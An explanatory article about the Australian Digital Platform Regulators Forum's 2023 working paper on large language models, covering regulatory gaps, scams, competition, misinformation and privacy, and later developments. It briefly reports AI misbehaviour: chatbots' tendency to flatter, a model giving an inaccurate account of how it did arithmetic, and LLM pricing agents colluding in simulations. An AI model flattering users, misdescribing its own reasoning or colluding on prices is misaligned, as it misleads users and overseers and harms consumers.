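# Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum working paper on large language models (2023)

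## The four regulators and how they came to write the paper, 2022 to 2023

*Examination of technology: Large Language Models* is a working paper on the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Four Australian regulators wrote it as the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG). They dated it 25 October 2023 and published it on 23 November. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces competition and consumer law. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces privacy law, and the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety) administers the law on online safety. In the paper, they describe how the technology works and what risks and benefits it could bring to each of their fields.

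A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. By making these predictions one after another, it can answer a prompt in fluent prose. For convenience, DP-REG also used the term for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie, which are multimodal foundation models because they can handle other kinds of data besides text.

### The forum

The ACCC had been examining digital platforms since 2017, and by early 2022 the federal government had several reviews of platform regulation under way. The subjects overlapped. A platform's collection of user data, for example, raises a privacy question for one agency and a competition question for another. In March 2022 the four agencies formalised their existing cooperation (Cheik-Hussein, 2022, *Australian authorities collaborate to keep an eye on digital platforms*). Rod Sims, who then chaired the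 ACCC, told iTnews that working with the other agencies was vital while the ACCC considered whether platforms needed further regulation (*Australian watchdogs create Digital Platform Regulators Forum*).

DP-REG has no decision-making powers. Each member keeps its own statute and enforcement powers, and can still act alone or with one other member. Under the original terms of reference, the chair rotated every six months and the members met every two months, according to iTnews. The heads of the four agencies agree on priorities each year. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands have similar bodies. A memorandum of understanding that the members signed in 2026 defines "digital platform" broadly enough to include search engines, social media, private messaging and online marketplaces.

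Three standing working groups do the day-to-day work. The Digital Technology Working Group studies technologies and what they mean for regulation. The Codes & Regulation Working Group tries to keep the members' rules consistent with one another, and the Data & Research Working Group helps members share data and research. The technology group took on both the study of algorithms and the study of LLMs.

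DP-REG's first study was on algorithms. Staff compiled *Literature summary* (2023), also known as Working Paper 1, through desk research and finished it in June 2023. *Literature summary* covers the algorithms that platforms use to moderate content, recommend it and target advertising, and groups the harms by whether they affect individuals, society or both. It describes, for example, an unavoidable trade-off in moderation tools that work by probability. These tools remove some harmless posts, such as teaching material on breastfeeding that the software mistakes for pornography, and let through some harmful ones, such as disinformation presented as credible news. A platform that reduces one kind of error tends to get more of the other. The regulators acknowledged that research in the field was highly US-centric and said they had looked for studies from elsewhere. They left out algorithmic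 collusion, in which pricing software keeps competitors' prices high, because they had chosen topics that concerned all four of them.

The four heads, Gina Cass-Gottlieb of the ACCC, Nerida O'Loughlin of the ACMA, Angelene Falk of the OAIC and Julie Inman Grant of eSafety, met on 20 June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's public release, to set priorities for 2023–24. They kept their three existing priorities: the impact of algorithms, platform transparency, and collaboration and skills among the members. They added a fourth, the benefits, risks and harms of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. The communique of 4 July, OAIC's *Digital Platform Regulators Forum puts generative AI on agenda* (2023), lists the study of LLMs among the past year's work and promises a working paper "shortly". The paper came out more than four months later, and in the meantime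 the regulators had a government consultation to answer.

### The consultation of 2023 and the joint submission

The government had already asked for scientific advice, and its National Science and Technology Council commissioned an expert report on generative AI, dated 24 March 2023. The regulators later cited this report in six of their working paper's 117 endnotes. On 1 June the Minister for Industry and Science, Ed Husic, released it with a discussion paper on the regulation of AI. In *Safe and responsible AI*, Husic presented the report as the scientific basis for the discussion and asked whether Australia's existing safeguards were still fit for purpose.

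The law firm Cornwalls, in *Mind the Gap* (2023), noted that the discussion paper put 20 questions to the public, with answers due by 26 July. The heads of the four regulators signed their joint submission that day, but the consultation stayed open until 4 August, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*. The regulators announced their submission on 11 September and later attached it to the working paper as Attachment A.

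The regulators' central position was that the government should first work out how far existing law already protected people from the risks of AI. Where it found gaps, it should strengthen the existing frameworks, including through reforms already under consideration. It should consider a separate regime for AI only after that. The government's discussion paper had already called an understanding of existing regulation the starting point for any response, in a passage quoted in Cyber Daily's *Australian government releases discussion paper on the responsible use of AI* (2023). DP-REG added a clear preference for repairing existing frameworks before building a new one. In its announcement, DP-REG (2023) also stressed coordination between regulators and the rest of government.

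The consumer group CHOICE wanted more, including economy-wide laws on AI and a new AI Commissioner. Its *Submission to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Discussion Paper* proposed a commissioner who would work closely with the existing regulators and bring specialist experience that they lacked. It also proposed that consumers harmed by an AI system be able to seek redress. CHOICE feared that Australia would otherwise fall behind other countries. The two sides agreed on some reforms, including a digital ombudsman that the ACCC had recommended, but disagreed on whether those reforms would be enough.

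In their submission, the regulators openly set out a fairly long list of gaps in their existing laws. It is still fair to discount their views on those laws somewhat, because agencies might be expected to prefer the statutes they administer.

### What each regulator's law could do about AI

The table gives the position that the regulators described in July 2023.

| Regulator | Main law | What it could already do about AI | Where it fell short |
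|---|---|---|---|
| ACCC | Competition and Consumer Act 2010, including the Australian Consumer Law | Act against misleading statements to consumers and against anti-competitive conduct, whether or not AI plays a part | No specific law to identify and block scams on digital platforms; some collusion between pricing algorithms probably legal |
| ACMA | Telecommunications Act 1997, with broadcasting codes of practice | Require phone companies to trace and block scam calls and texts; hold broadcasters to accuracy in news | Scam powers do not reach digital platforms; the misinformation code is voluntary |
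| OAIC | Privacy Act 1988 | Apply privacy principles wherever personal information goes into training, testing or running an AI system | People struggle to understand how AI systems handle their information; reform of the Act still pending |
| eSafety | Online Safety Act 2021 | Help people get AI-generated abuse taken down; demand safety reports from services; register industry codes | Little power before a product reaches the public |

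Some scams fell into a gap between two regulators. Under an industry code that the ACMA enforces, telecommunications companies must identify, trace and block scam calls and text messages, whether a person or a model wrote them. The code does not cover scams sent through social media services or internet messaging apps, and in 2023 no other specific law required those platforms to find and block them. DP-REG expected generative AI to make scams more numerous and more convincing, and to help scammers target people across several channels, so the gap was likely to matter more over time. In September 2022 the ACCC had proposed requiring platforms to act on reports of scams, fake reviews and harmful apps, verify certain business users, and submit to a new ombuds scheme for disputes they could not settle. The government was still considering the proposal.

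Consumer law had fewer gaps. Its bans on misleading conduct and false representations cover all products and services except financial ones, for which another regulator enforces similar rules. A firm that exaggerated what its AI product could do therefore already risked breaching them. The ACCC still wanted an economy-wide ban on unfair trading practices and an explicit duty to supply safe products. It also thought the law could be clearer about how it applies to digital products, partly because it may be hard to settle who is liable if a software update makes a smart home system unsafe.

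In competition law, the regulators worried that large platforms could use AI for self-preferencing, which means favouring their own products over those of rivals that depend on the platform, in ways that are hard to detect. The ACCC had proposed codes of conduct for designated platforms to deal with this. The regulators also considered algorithmic collusion, which they had left out of Working Paper 1. Suppose two competing shops each tell a learning algorithm to set prices that maximise profit. Each algorithm tries different prices and observes the results, and over time both may learn that high prices are profitable as long as the other shop's prices stay high too. Customers then pay more, much as they would under a cartel, even though the shops have made no agreement. DP-REG judged that such conduct was likely to be legal under the settings of the time, and proposed no specific fix.

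The ACMA had oversight of misinformation but few powers over it. The Australian Code of Practice on Disinformation and Misinformation commits its signatories to safeguards against harm, but the code is voluntary and an industry body, the Digital Industry Group Inc, manages it. The regulators pointed out that LLMs can produce large amounts of plausible false text at very low cost. The government was consulting on new powers in this area at the time of the submission.

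Unlike the other parts of the submission, the OAIC's part mostly defends the law as it stood. The Privacy Act rests on 13 Australian Privacy Principles, which bind government agencies and private organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million, with some exceptions. The principles cover personal information from collection to destruction. They also treat information that an algorithm creates about a person as information the organisation has collected, which matters for systems that generate text about people.

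DP-REG gave two reasons for keeping this approach. First, principles let each organisation judge what protection is appropriate to its size, resources and business model, so the same principle can suit a bank and a small software firm. Second, the principles don't refer to any particular technology, so lawmakers don't have to rewrite them whenever a new one arrives. The OAIC's guide to data analytics, for example, applied principles that had taken effect nearly a decade earlier to methods that had changed a great deal since. The regulators argued that detailed rules for a particular technology can suit some organisations badly and accidentally miss others that lawmakers meant to cover. Where more detail is needed, the Act already allows codes that spell out how the principles apply in particular circumstances.

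The case is reasonable, but the regulators themselves gave a reason to doubt it. Several of the principles rely on telling people what happens to their information and letting them see and correct it. The submission describes AI data handling as complex and opaque enough that people struggle to understand what happens to their information, which makes a right to notice less useful. The regulators looked for help to a separate review of the Privacy Act, whose proposals included a right to ask how an automated decision was made and a right to opt out of targeted advertising.

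eSafety's problem was one of timing. It ran four complaints schemes, covering illegal and restricted content, intimate images shared without consent, cyberbullying of children and abuse of adults, and all of them extended to AI-generated material. It had also issued 13 notices since August 2022 that required companies to report on their safety measures, and it had registered five industry codes due to take effect in December 2023. Most of these tools bear on a service only once Australians can use it. The main instrument for the earlier stage was Safety by Design, eSafety's programme for building protections into a product from the start, and companies could ignore it because it was voluntary. Developers make many of their most important safety decisions, such as what to remove from training data, before release. The regulators therefore asked the government to consider oversight that begins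 earlier.

That request fits a little awkwardly with the OAIC's preference for neutral principles and the general advice to use existing law first. The submission leaves open whether oversight of AI before release would be an amendment to the Online Safety Act or the start of a separate regime, which would depend on how far the oversight went.

The four regulators already had trouble using their investigative powers to obtain algorithms and code, which companies may store in other countries, and they expected wider use of AI to make this harder. They also feared that people could flood public consultations with machine-written submissions, which would take up staff time and disadvantage people writing in good faith.

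### Drafting, status and limits

All four regulators worked on the LLM paper during the same period. Its endnotes cite web pages that staff consulted in March and May 2023, a discussion at a conference on LLMs in Sydney in April, and news reports from as late as 25 September. The regulators thanked seven outside experts for their views on generative AI: Ke Deng, Mark Sanderson and Jenny Zhang of RMIT, Joanne Gray and Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney, Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology, and Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute. None of them came from a company that sells LLMs. This may have been deliberate, since DP-REG says in the paper that independent technical advice is hard to get when so much of the expertise is inside the regulated firms.

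The regulators released the two working papers together on 23 November to mark the launch of the forum's website. In the joint media release, OAIC (2023) noted two events that had come too late for the papers. President Biden had issued an executive order about AI, and Australia had joined 27 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. In the week of the release, eSafety had also opened consultation on draft industry standards that covered, among other things, the use of generative AI to make child sexual abuse material.

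The paper has no legal force. The regulators offered it as general guidance, warned that it might contain generalisations, and told anyone republishing it to check that the information was still current. They did not analyse how Australian law applies to the risks they described, or propose reforms. For the law, they referred readers to Attachment A, the joint submission, which was three months older than the rest of the paper. In the attachment, eSafety has yet to decide on a code for search engines and is still drafting its position statement on generative AI, but according to the body of the paper, it published the statement in August and registered the code in September.

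DP-REG also set aside copyright and anti-discrimination law, which were not the main responsibility of any of the four regulators, and said that the paper did not cover bias and discrimination. The regulators still warn in the part on the media that LLMs can reproduce biases in their training data, and they mention discriminatory results in the part on privacy. They discuss copyright lawsuits as a competition issue. Microsoft had promised to defend customers of its Copilot software against copyright claims and pay any damages, and the regulators thought that smaller rivals might be unable to afford the same promise.

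## What the paper said about the technology, consumers and competition, and what followed

### From prompt to answer

DP-REG described a chatbot's reply as a series of steps. The model turns the prompt into numbers (encoding), with similar prompts getting similar values. In some systems the numbers also capture the earlier conversation. The numbers then pass through a neural network made up of layers of simple units, or nodes. Each node applies weights, which are the model's parameters, to the numbers it receives and passes on a result. The software converts the last layer's numbers back into text (decoding). Some systems then check the text for offensive or prohibited content before sending it to the user.

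An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The description above is correct as far as it goes, but it reads as though the network produces the whole answer at once. The final numbers are scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and the software turns them into probabilities. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens have any chance of coming next. The figures are invented.

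| Next token | Probability | Probability at a lower temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 99.2% |
| Sydney | 8% | 0.8% |
| Melbourne | 2% | less than 0.1% |

The software usually picks a token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. In about 8 runs out of 100 it would pick Sydney, and the user would read a fluent false statement. Developers can make this rarer by lowering a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of one half, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the last column. A lower temperature doesn't help when the model gives its highest probability to a wrong answer. After picking a token, the software adds it to the prompt and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes.

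The regulators also left out the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A model that has only learned to continue text may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example conversations and then often on human feedback. For the feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the LLM's weights so that its answers score higher. This stage produces much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests. It also contributes to its tendency to flatter, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

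### Understanding and synthetic data

DP-REG said that LLMs don't "really understand" language. Its source was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that the text an LLM produces is not grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. On this view, people see meaning in the text because they are used to finding it in what other people write.

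The working paper's point about a model of the world has become harder to defend. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how one of the company's models completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model represented Texas internally before answering Austin. When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. This suggests that it was combining two facts rather than just repeating a familiar string of words. Another result gives sceptics some support. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the one, but internally it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

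The ACCC has also changed how it describes the technology. Its *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025), an industry snapshot based on desk research, said that new models were increasingly capable of "deep reasoning" and gave more accurate results. Whether such reasoning counts as understanding depends partly on how the term is defined. The regulators' practical warning holds either way, because a fluent answer can still be false and users may trust it too much.

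DP-REG also worried that developers would run short of human writing and train models on synthetic data produced by other models. The regulators cited *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), in which Sina Alemohammad and colleagues trained successive generations of models on their predecessors' output. The quality or diversity of the output declined when each generation received too little fresh real data. The experiments used image generators, so they were indirect evidence about LLMs.

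Developers have since used synthetic text productively. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model made them much better at mathematics and programming. Developers can check many answers in these subjects and discard the wrong ones. The concern is stronger for machine-written text that developers collect from the web without checking it.

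### The evidence behind the paper

The working paper reviews what others had written. The regulators ran no experiments or surveys for it, and its 117 endnotes cite more journalism than research. The count below classifies each endnote by the first source it cites.

| Type of source | Endnotes |
|---|---|
| News outlets and magazines | 44 |
| Companies, law firms, market researchers and blogs | 28 |
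| Academic papers, universities, research institutes and non-profits | 22 |
| Governments, regulators and other public bodies | 16 |
| No published source (definitions, cross-references, a conference discussion) | 7 |

A few notes could go in a neighbouring row without changing the overall picture. The reliance on news is understandable for a technology that had reached the public less than a year earlier, but it means that many of the paper's claims about harm rest on single incidents or predictions.

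The paper also contains slips that can be checked within the document. To illustrate how much training data LLMs need, DP-REG reported that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters, but parameters are the weights inside the model and don't directly measure the amount of data. The paper dates *Stochastic Parrots* to 2022 in the text and to March 2021 in the endnote. It gives a forecast of US$51.8 billion for the generative AI market "as early as 2027", but the headline of the press release it cites has 2028. The claim that more and better training data makes models more accurate matters to the competition argument, but its endnote refers only to an earlier note that defines a language model. A sentence about a chatbot on an eating disorder hotline cites an article about a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

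None of these errors overturns a conclusion, but they suggest the paper was only lightly checked, so its figures are best verified against their original sources before being quoted.

### Scams, fake reviews and claims about AI

In the working paper, DP-REG explained how LLMs could produce the scams it had predicted in its joint submission, and at lower cost. In phishing, a scammer poses as a bank or another trusted organisation to obtain passwords or card numbers. A scammer could feed a bank's real messages into a model and get back a convincing imitation with no spelling mistakes. The model could also use details from a person's social media posts to tailor the message to them, and continue the conversation if they replied.

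Automation could save even more labour in romance scams, which depend on long conversations. Many scams already started with a bot that found likely victims and passed them to human operators, and a more convincing bot would pass on more people. The regulators also expected better fake documents and websites, and malicious code from people who couldn't write it themselves. Four of the endnotes in this part cite Norton or McAfee, which sell security software and so have a commercial interest in the threat.

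Reported scam losses in Australia fell from $3.1 billion in 2022 to $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.0 billion in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, which the ACCC runs. This doesn't refute the regulators' forecast, which concerned the number and quality of scams rather than the money lost. The centre opened in July 2023, and banks and telephone companies were doing more to block scams, so losses could fall even as scammers' tools improved. In its December 2025 snapshot, the ACCC reported that scammers were increasingly using generative AI, including for fake websites, celebrity deepfakes and deceptive chatbots.

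In February 2025, Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act, which addresses the gap in scam law that the regulators described in 2023. The Act lets the government designate industries whose members must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. The government named banks, telecommunications companies and certain digital platforms, including social media, as the first candidates, but the duties apply to an industry only once the government designates it.

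The paper gave less attention to fake reviews. The regulators thought LLMs would make them more numerous and more persuasive, which would mislead shoppers and disadvantage honest sellers. Two years later, in a statement on its snapshot, the ACCC still described fake reviews mainly as something AI "may" be used for, but it was already seeing false representations of products. For example, "ghost websites" that pose as local businesses often use AI-generated images to look credible.

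The ACCC has already used general consumer law against fake endorsements. The teeth-whitening brand Hismile paid $138,600 over videos that presented its staff as ordinary shoppers, according to Rijo's *Explaining ACCC* (2026).

The regulators also foresaw exaggerated claims about AI products. They cited a United States Federal Trade Commission warning to marketers not to overstate what an AI product can do, claim without proof that it is better than a product without AI, or label a product "AI-enabled" when it uses no AI. The ACCC repeated the concern in 2025, adding that customers might pay more for AI functions that are less advanced than advertised.

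The ACCC's largest consumer case involving an AI product concerns a different issue, whether Microsoft misled subscribers about their options when it raised prices. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 home subscriptions on 31 October 2024 and raised the annual price of the Personal plan from $109 to $159 and the Family plan from $139 to $179. The ACCC alleges that two emails and a blog post gave about 2.7 million subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but they saw this option only after they had begun to cancel. The ACCC sued in the Federal Court in October 2025, seeking penalties and redress for customers.

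Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who moved to the Classic plan by the end of the year. The law firm Maddocks (2025) noted that this was not a settlement. In its defence, Microsoft admits that the emails and blog post did not mention the Classic plan. It argues that software subscribers expect continual change, and that the plan was a temporary offer to retain people who were leaving. It also points out that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions.

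Lawyers at Maddocks expected Microsoft to find these arguments difficult to win, because courts look at the overall impression a message leaves on an ordinary consumer (*Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?*, 2026). This seems right, because explaining why Microsoft added Copilot does not explain why it left out the cheaper plan. The court had not ruled by 20 July 2026. On 29 July, the British competition regulator opened an investigation into similar conduct, Stanciuc reported in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026).

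Liability questions may get harder when AI systems act for a business. A Treasury review found no evidence that the existing rules for attributing liability to companies were unsuitable where suppliers and manufacturers adopt AI. The ACCC accepted this but thought the rules might need another look because of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human input. It also warned that evidence could be missing if a system doesn't keep a record of what it told a customer.

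### Why LLM markets might concentrate

DP-REG argued that the economics of LLMs favour firms that are already large. Training needs a great deal of data, much of which platforms already hold, and some platforms were beginning to restrict access to theirs. Reddit had announced charges, and X had ended OpenAI's access. Training also needs chips and data centres that few companies own, so a start-up would probably have to rent them from Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which might also be its competitors. The largest firms can more easily hire scarce staff and bear legal risks such as copyright claims. Once a service is running, it can benefit from a feedback loop in which users provide data that improves the service, which then attracts more users.

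The regulators qualified their argument about market concentration by noting that, beyond a certain size, extra data and computing bring diminishing returns. If returns fall quickly enough, a smaller firm can come close to the leader's quality at much lower cost. The argument therefore depends on how much a small difference in quality matters to customers, which the regulators didn't estimate.

Evidence from 2025 supports the argument better for infrastructure than for models. The ACCC expected Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to make $627 billion in capital expenditure that year, much of it for AI. But the models it named as leading across several benchmarks came from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and their scores were fairly close. Of these four, only Google was already a dominant platform when DP-REG wrote. However, Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI,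 which limits the independence of those two developers. The ACCC also pointed to deals in which a large firm hires a start-up's experts and licenses its technology without buying the company. Some foreign regulators were considering treating such deals as mergers.

DP-REG then considered how a dominant firm could use an LLM against its rivals. Self-preferencing is especially hard to notice in a chatbot. A search page shows several results for the user to compare, but a chatbot may recommend a single product without disclosing that its operator owns the product or was paid to recommend it. Tying means making one product available only with another. For example, a firm with a "must-have" LLM might require customers to use its browser too. A firm could also deny rivals the data they need to answer questions about recent events. Microsoft had reportedly threatened a similar step in March 2023,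 restricting Bing's search data for customers who were building competitors to GPT-4.

The Microsoft 365 case somewhat resembles tying, although the ACCC brought it under consumer law. The regulators had imagined a firm using an essential LLM to sell other software, whereas Microsoft added an LLM to office software that many households already considered essential.

The regulators distinguished two ways LLMs could help firms collude. In "generative collusion", a firm's model reads the prices and contract terms that competitors' chatbots offer and suggests changes to the firm's own terms. For example, if one airline's chatbot quotes $300 for a flight, a rival's model might recommend raising the rival's $250 fare to match. In "platform collusion", competitors give commercially sensitive prices to the same LLM and learn about one another by asking it the right questions. This works only if information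 from one customer can reach another, which a provider could prevent by keeping customers' data separate.

By December 2025 the ACCC was more concerned that agents might learn to collude without anyone intending it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had LLM agents set prices in simulated markets, and the agents arrived at prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Real markets are more complex than simulations, but the result gives the concern some experimental support.

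### The forecast about search

Search was the regulators' most detailed example. The ACCC had put Google's share of Australian search at 94% in 2021, and Google was the default on the great majority of browsers. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a new version of Bing that used GPT-4. Downloads of the Bing app rose tenfold after the announcement, and traffic to Bing grew by 15.8% in about six weeks. Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default on its phones, and commentators predicted real competition in search.

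DP-REG judged that the potential for disruption "may have been overstated" because Google already showed direct answers to some questions, LLMs' errors could put people off, and large platforms were quick to buy or copy new technology. DP-REG's example of a failed challenger was Neeva, a subscription search engine that had invested in LLMs and aimed to be the first to give cited AI answers to most queries. Neeva announced in May 2023 that it would withdraw from the market.

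Bing's growth was also smaller than it sounded. Its Australian share in 2021 was 3.9%, and a 15.8% rise from that base would add only about 0.6 of a percentage point. Neeva's failure is weaker evidence than the regulators suggested, since a small company selling subscriptions in competition with a free, dominant rival might have failed with any technology.

The ACCC returned to the question in a 2024 issues paper, saying that AI could either strengthen Google's position or disrupt the market. It reported that Google's desktop share had fallen slightly, from 89% to 86%, while its share on mobile devices was around 98%, according to iTnews' *ACCC examines AI's influence on internet search*. Google argued in its submission that established competitors were using AI to become more attractive. It also cited a survey of young people in which 67% said they searched on Instagram, 62% on TikTok and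 61% on Google.

The ACCC's *Interim report 9* (2024) found that Google still had 94% of the Australian search market in August 2024 and Bing had 4.7%. Google was the default on more than 91% of mobile browsers and 77% of desktop browsers. The ACCC concluded that the effects of AI on search appeared limited so far, but that it was too early to be certain what would happen to competition.

DP-REG's forecast therefore held for its first year. However, the 94% figure counts only searches made on search engines, so it doesn't show how many questions people ask chatbots instead. Google could lose a large part of its queries to chatbots and still have 94% of the remaining searches. At the end of 2025, the ACCC reported that new browsers with built-in AI could significantly change how people use the web. DP-REG had named browsers as one of the markets where a strong LLM might give a firm an advantage.

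The ACCC has had more success against Google's default agreements than against the wider problem. Google admitted to agreements under which the telecommunications companies Telstra and Optus pre-installed only Google Search on Android phones they sold. The Federal Court confirmed a $55 million penalty on 2 December 2025, and Google gave court-enforceable undertakings, according to Maddocks. ACCC Deputy Chair Mick Keogh said the outcome could give millions of Australians more choice of search engine.

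Broader rules have taken longer. The ACCC's five-year inquiry into digital platforms ended with its *March 2025 final report*, released on 23 June 2025, which covered generative AI among other emerging issues. According to the ACCC's later summary, the report renewed the call for mandatory codes for designated platforms and added recommendations to give the ACCC a continuing role in monitoring emerging technologies and to make DP-REG permanent with adequate resources.

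The government supported a new competition regime in principle in December 2023, after accepting that existing competition law was not enough by itself. The Treasury consulted on the regime from December 2024 to February 2025, with app marketplaces and advertising technology as the first candidates for designation. According to Rijo, the government had not introduced the legislation by September 2026. But in March 2026, Parliament doubled the fixed component of the maximum penalty in ACCC cases to $100 million for conduct from 28 March onwards.

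## What the paper said about information, privacy and online safety, and what followed

### False answers and propaganda

A model that generates plausible text will sometimes produce false statements. In the working paper's section on the media, DP-REG warned that these errors sound authoritative, so even experts can miss them. One of the paper's sources discussed Galactica, a model that Meta had trained on scientific text and took offline in November 2022, within days of its release, because it produced plausible nonsense. Training data also ends at a certain date, so a model that can't look up newer sources may answer questions about current news with outdated information.

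Chatbots now routinely search the web, which makes outdated answers less common but doesn't guarantee accurate news summaries. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers from four leading AI assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences, and newer models may do better, but the result supports the regulators' 2023 warning.

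DP-REG was also concerned about deliberate falsehoods. A propaganda campaign used to need many writers, or bots whose repetitive messages were easy to spot. With an LLM, one person can cheaply produce thousands of differently worded posts, or imitate the style of a newspaper or government agency. The regulators cited a March 2023 test by NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites. NewsGuard asked GPT-4 to write about each of 100 false narratives. GPT-4 complied every time, while its predecessor complied 80 times.

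In May 2023 NewsGuard identified 49 websites in seven languages that used LLMs to write most or all of their articles. Some articles promoted vaccine conspiracy theories. By May 2025 NewsGuard had counted 1,271 such sites. The growth fits DP-REG's view that LLMs make content farms easier to run, but it doesn't show how many people read or believe the articles.

Chatbots can now also pick up propaganda through web search, a risk the regulators didn't discuss. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. The network had few human readers, but it published millions of articles a year, which chatbots could find through search or learn from in training.

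DP-REG expected LLMs to help students, including people with disabilities and those learning in a second language. DP-REG also said LLMs could recommend relevant news, suggest story ideas and corrections to journalists, and help fact-checkers get through large amounts of material. The evidence for these benefits was thin. The endnote for the claim about fact-checkers cites an article headlined "Google Bard fails to deliver on its promise".

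### The misinformation bill and payment for news

The government tried to give the ACMA the powers over misinformation that it lacked in 2023. A bill introduced in September 2024 would have let the ACMA demand information from platforms, approve enforceable industry codes and set its own standards if the codes failed. The ACMA would mainly have supervised the platforms' systems, while the platforms made decisions about individual posts. Critics thought the definition of misinformation was too broad and would lead platforms to remove lawful opinions. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but the government withdrew it on 24 November 2024 because it couldn't find enough votes in the Senate.

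That left the voluntary code. In 2023 the ACMA had recommended that the code's industry managers and signatories consider whether it dealt adequately with generative AI. Within days of the working paper's release, the managers removed X as a signatory because it had closed a channel for reporting electoral misinformation before a national referendum. The case showed the limits of a voluntary scheme, since removal was the heaviest penalty the managers could impose and it released X from its commitments.

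LLMs can also weaken the news business by using journalism, including articles behind paywalls, without paying for it. A reader who gets a summary from a chatbot or at the top of a search page may not visit the publisher's site, so the publisher loses advertising revenue and possible subscribers. Rod Sims, the former ACCC chair, had therefore called for the News Media Bargaining Code to cover LLMs. Under the code, the government can designate a platform, which must then bargain with publishers and accept an arbitrator's decision if they can't agree on a price.

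The government has never designated a platform. The threat of designation persuaded Google and Meta to sign deals with publishers, but Meta announced in March 2024 that it wouldn't renew its deals. A platform could also avoid the code by removing news altogether, as Meta had done in Canada. In December 2024 the government proposed a News Bargaining Incentive, a charge on large search and social media companies that they could reduce by paying publishers. The charge would apply whether or not a company carried news. *Digital duty of care* (2026), by the law firm Mallesons, lists a revised version of the incentive among the government's recent technology measures.

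The 2024 proposal didn't directly address Sims's request because it targeted search and social media, not LLM developers as such. Publishers kept some leverage through copyright, since in October 2025 the government ruled out an exception that would have let developers copy Australian works for AI training without permission. This helps publishers less against developers that train their models overseas.

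### Personal information in models

LLM developers can scrape personal information from websites for training or collect it from users' prompts. In both cases, DP-REG thought people often wouldn't know what happened to their information. Someone who posted in a public forum ten years ago didn't expect a company to train a chatbot on the post. A user who describes a medical problem to a chatbot may not realise that the company keeps the conversation. The regulators also predicted that firms would train models on customer data and use them to write advertisements aimed at individual people. They named no benefits in the part on privacy, although elsewhere they suggested that AI could help explain requests for consent.

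Some developers had begun to let users export their data or ask for its correction or deletion. These rights are hard to apply to a trained model because information about a person is spread across its weights, rather than kept in a separate record that can be deleted, as it would be in a customer database. A developer can remove the person's data before training the next model, or block certain answers from the current one, but neither step reliably removes the information from the current weights.

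The paper gave two examples of false statements about people, one of which concerned Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in regional Victoria. ChatGPT had described Hood as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal, but he was the whistleblower and had never been charged. Hood considered suing OpenAI for defamation but had dropped the idea by early 2024. In December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write his name. The filter blocked true statements along with the false one, including those about other people called Brian Hood.

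Mark Walters, an American radio host, did sue OpenAI. When a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, it falsely said that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT warned users about errors and the journalist soon established that the claim was false. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and had suffered no actual damage. Hood's case might have gone differently, since Australian defamation law doesn't generally require the plaintiff to prove fault. But it does require serious harm, which would be hard to show if only one sceptical person had read the statement.

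The regulators warned about data breaches, citing both the large stores of data that LLM services keep and people's willingness to confide in chatbots. In an Australian case in March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet of applicants to a flood recovery programme. The authority said the breach might affect up to 3,000 people. No hacker was involved, and a rule against entering personal information into public chatbots could have prevented it.

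The OAIC recommended such a rule as best practice in October 2024, when it published one guide for organisations that use AI products and another for developers that train generative models. According to the guides, the Privacy Act covers personal information that an AI system makes up, so the duty to take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy can apply to a false statement like the one about Hood. Developers can't assume they may train on personal information just because it is public, and they generally need consent to collect sensitive information, such as health data. The guides give the OAIC's interpretation of the Act but don't create new duties.

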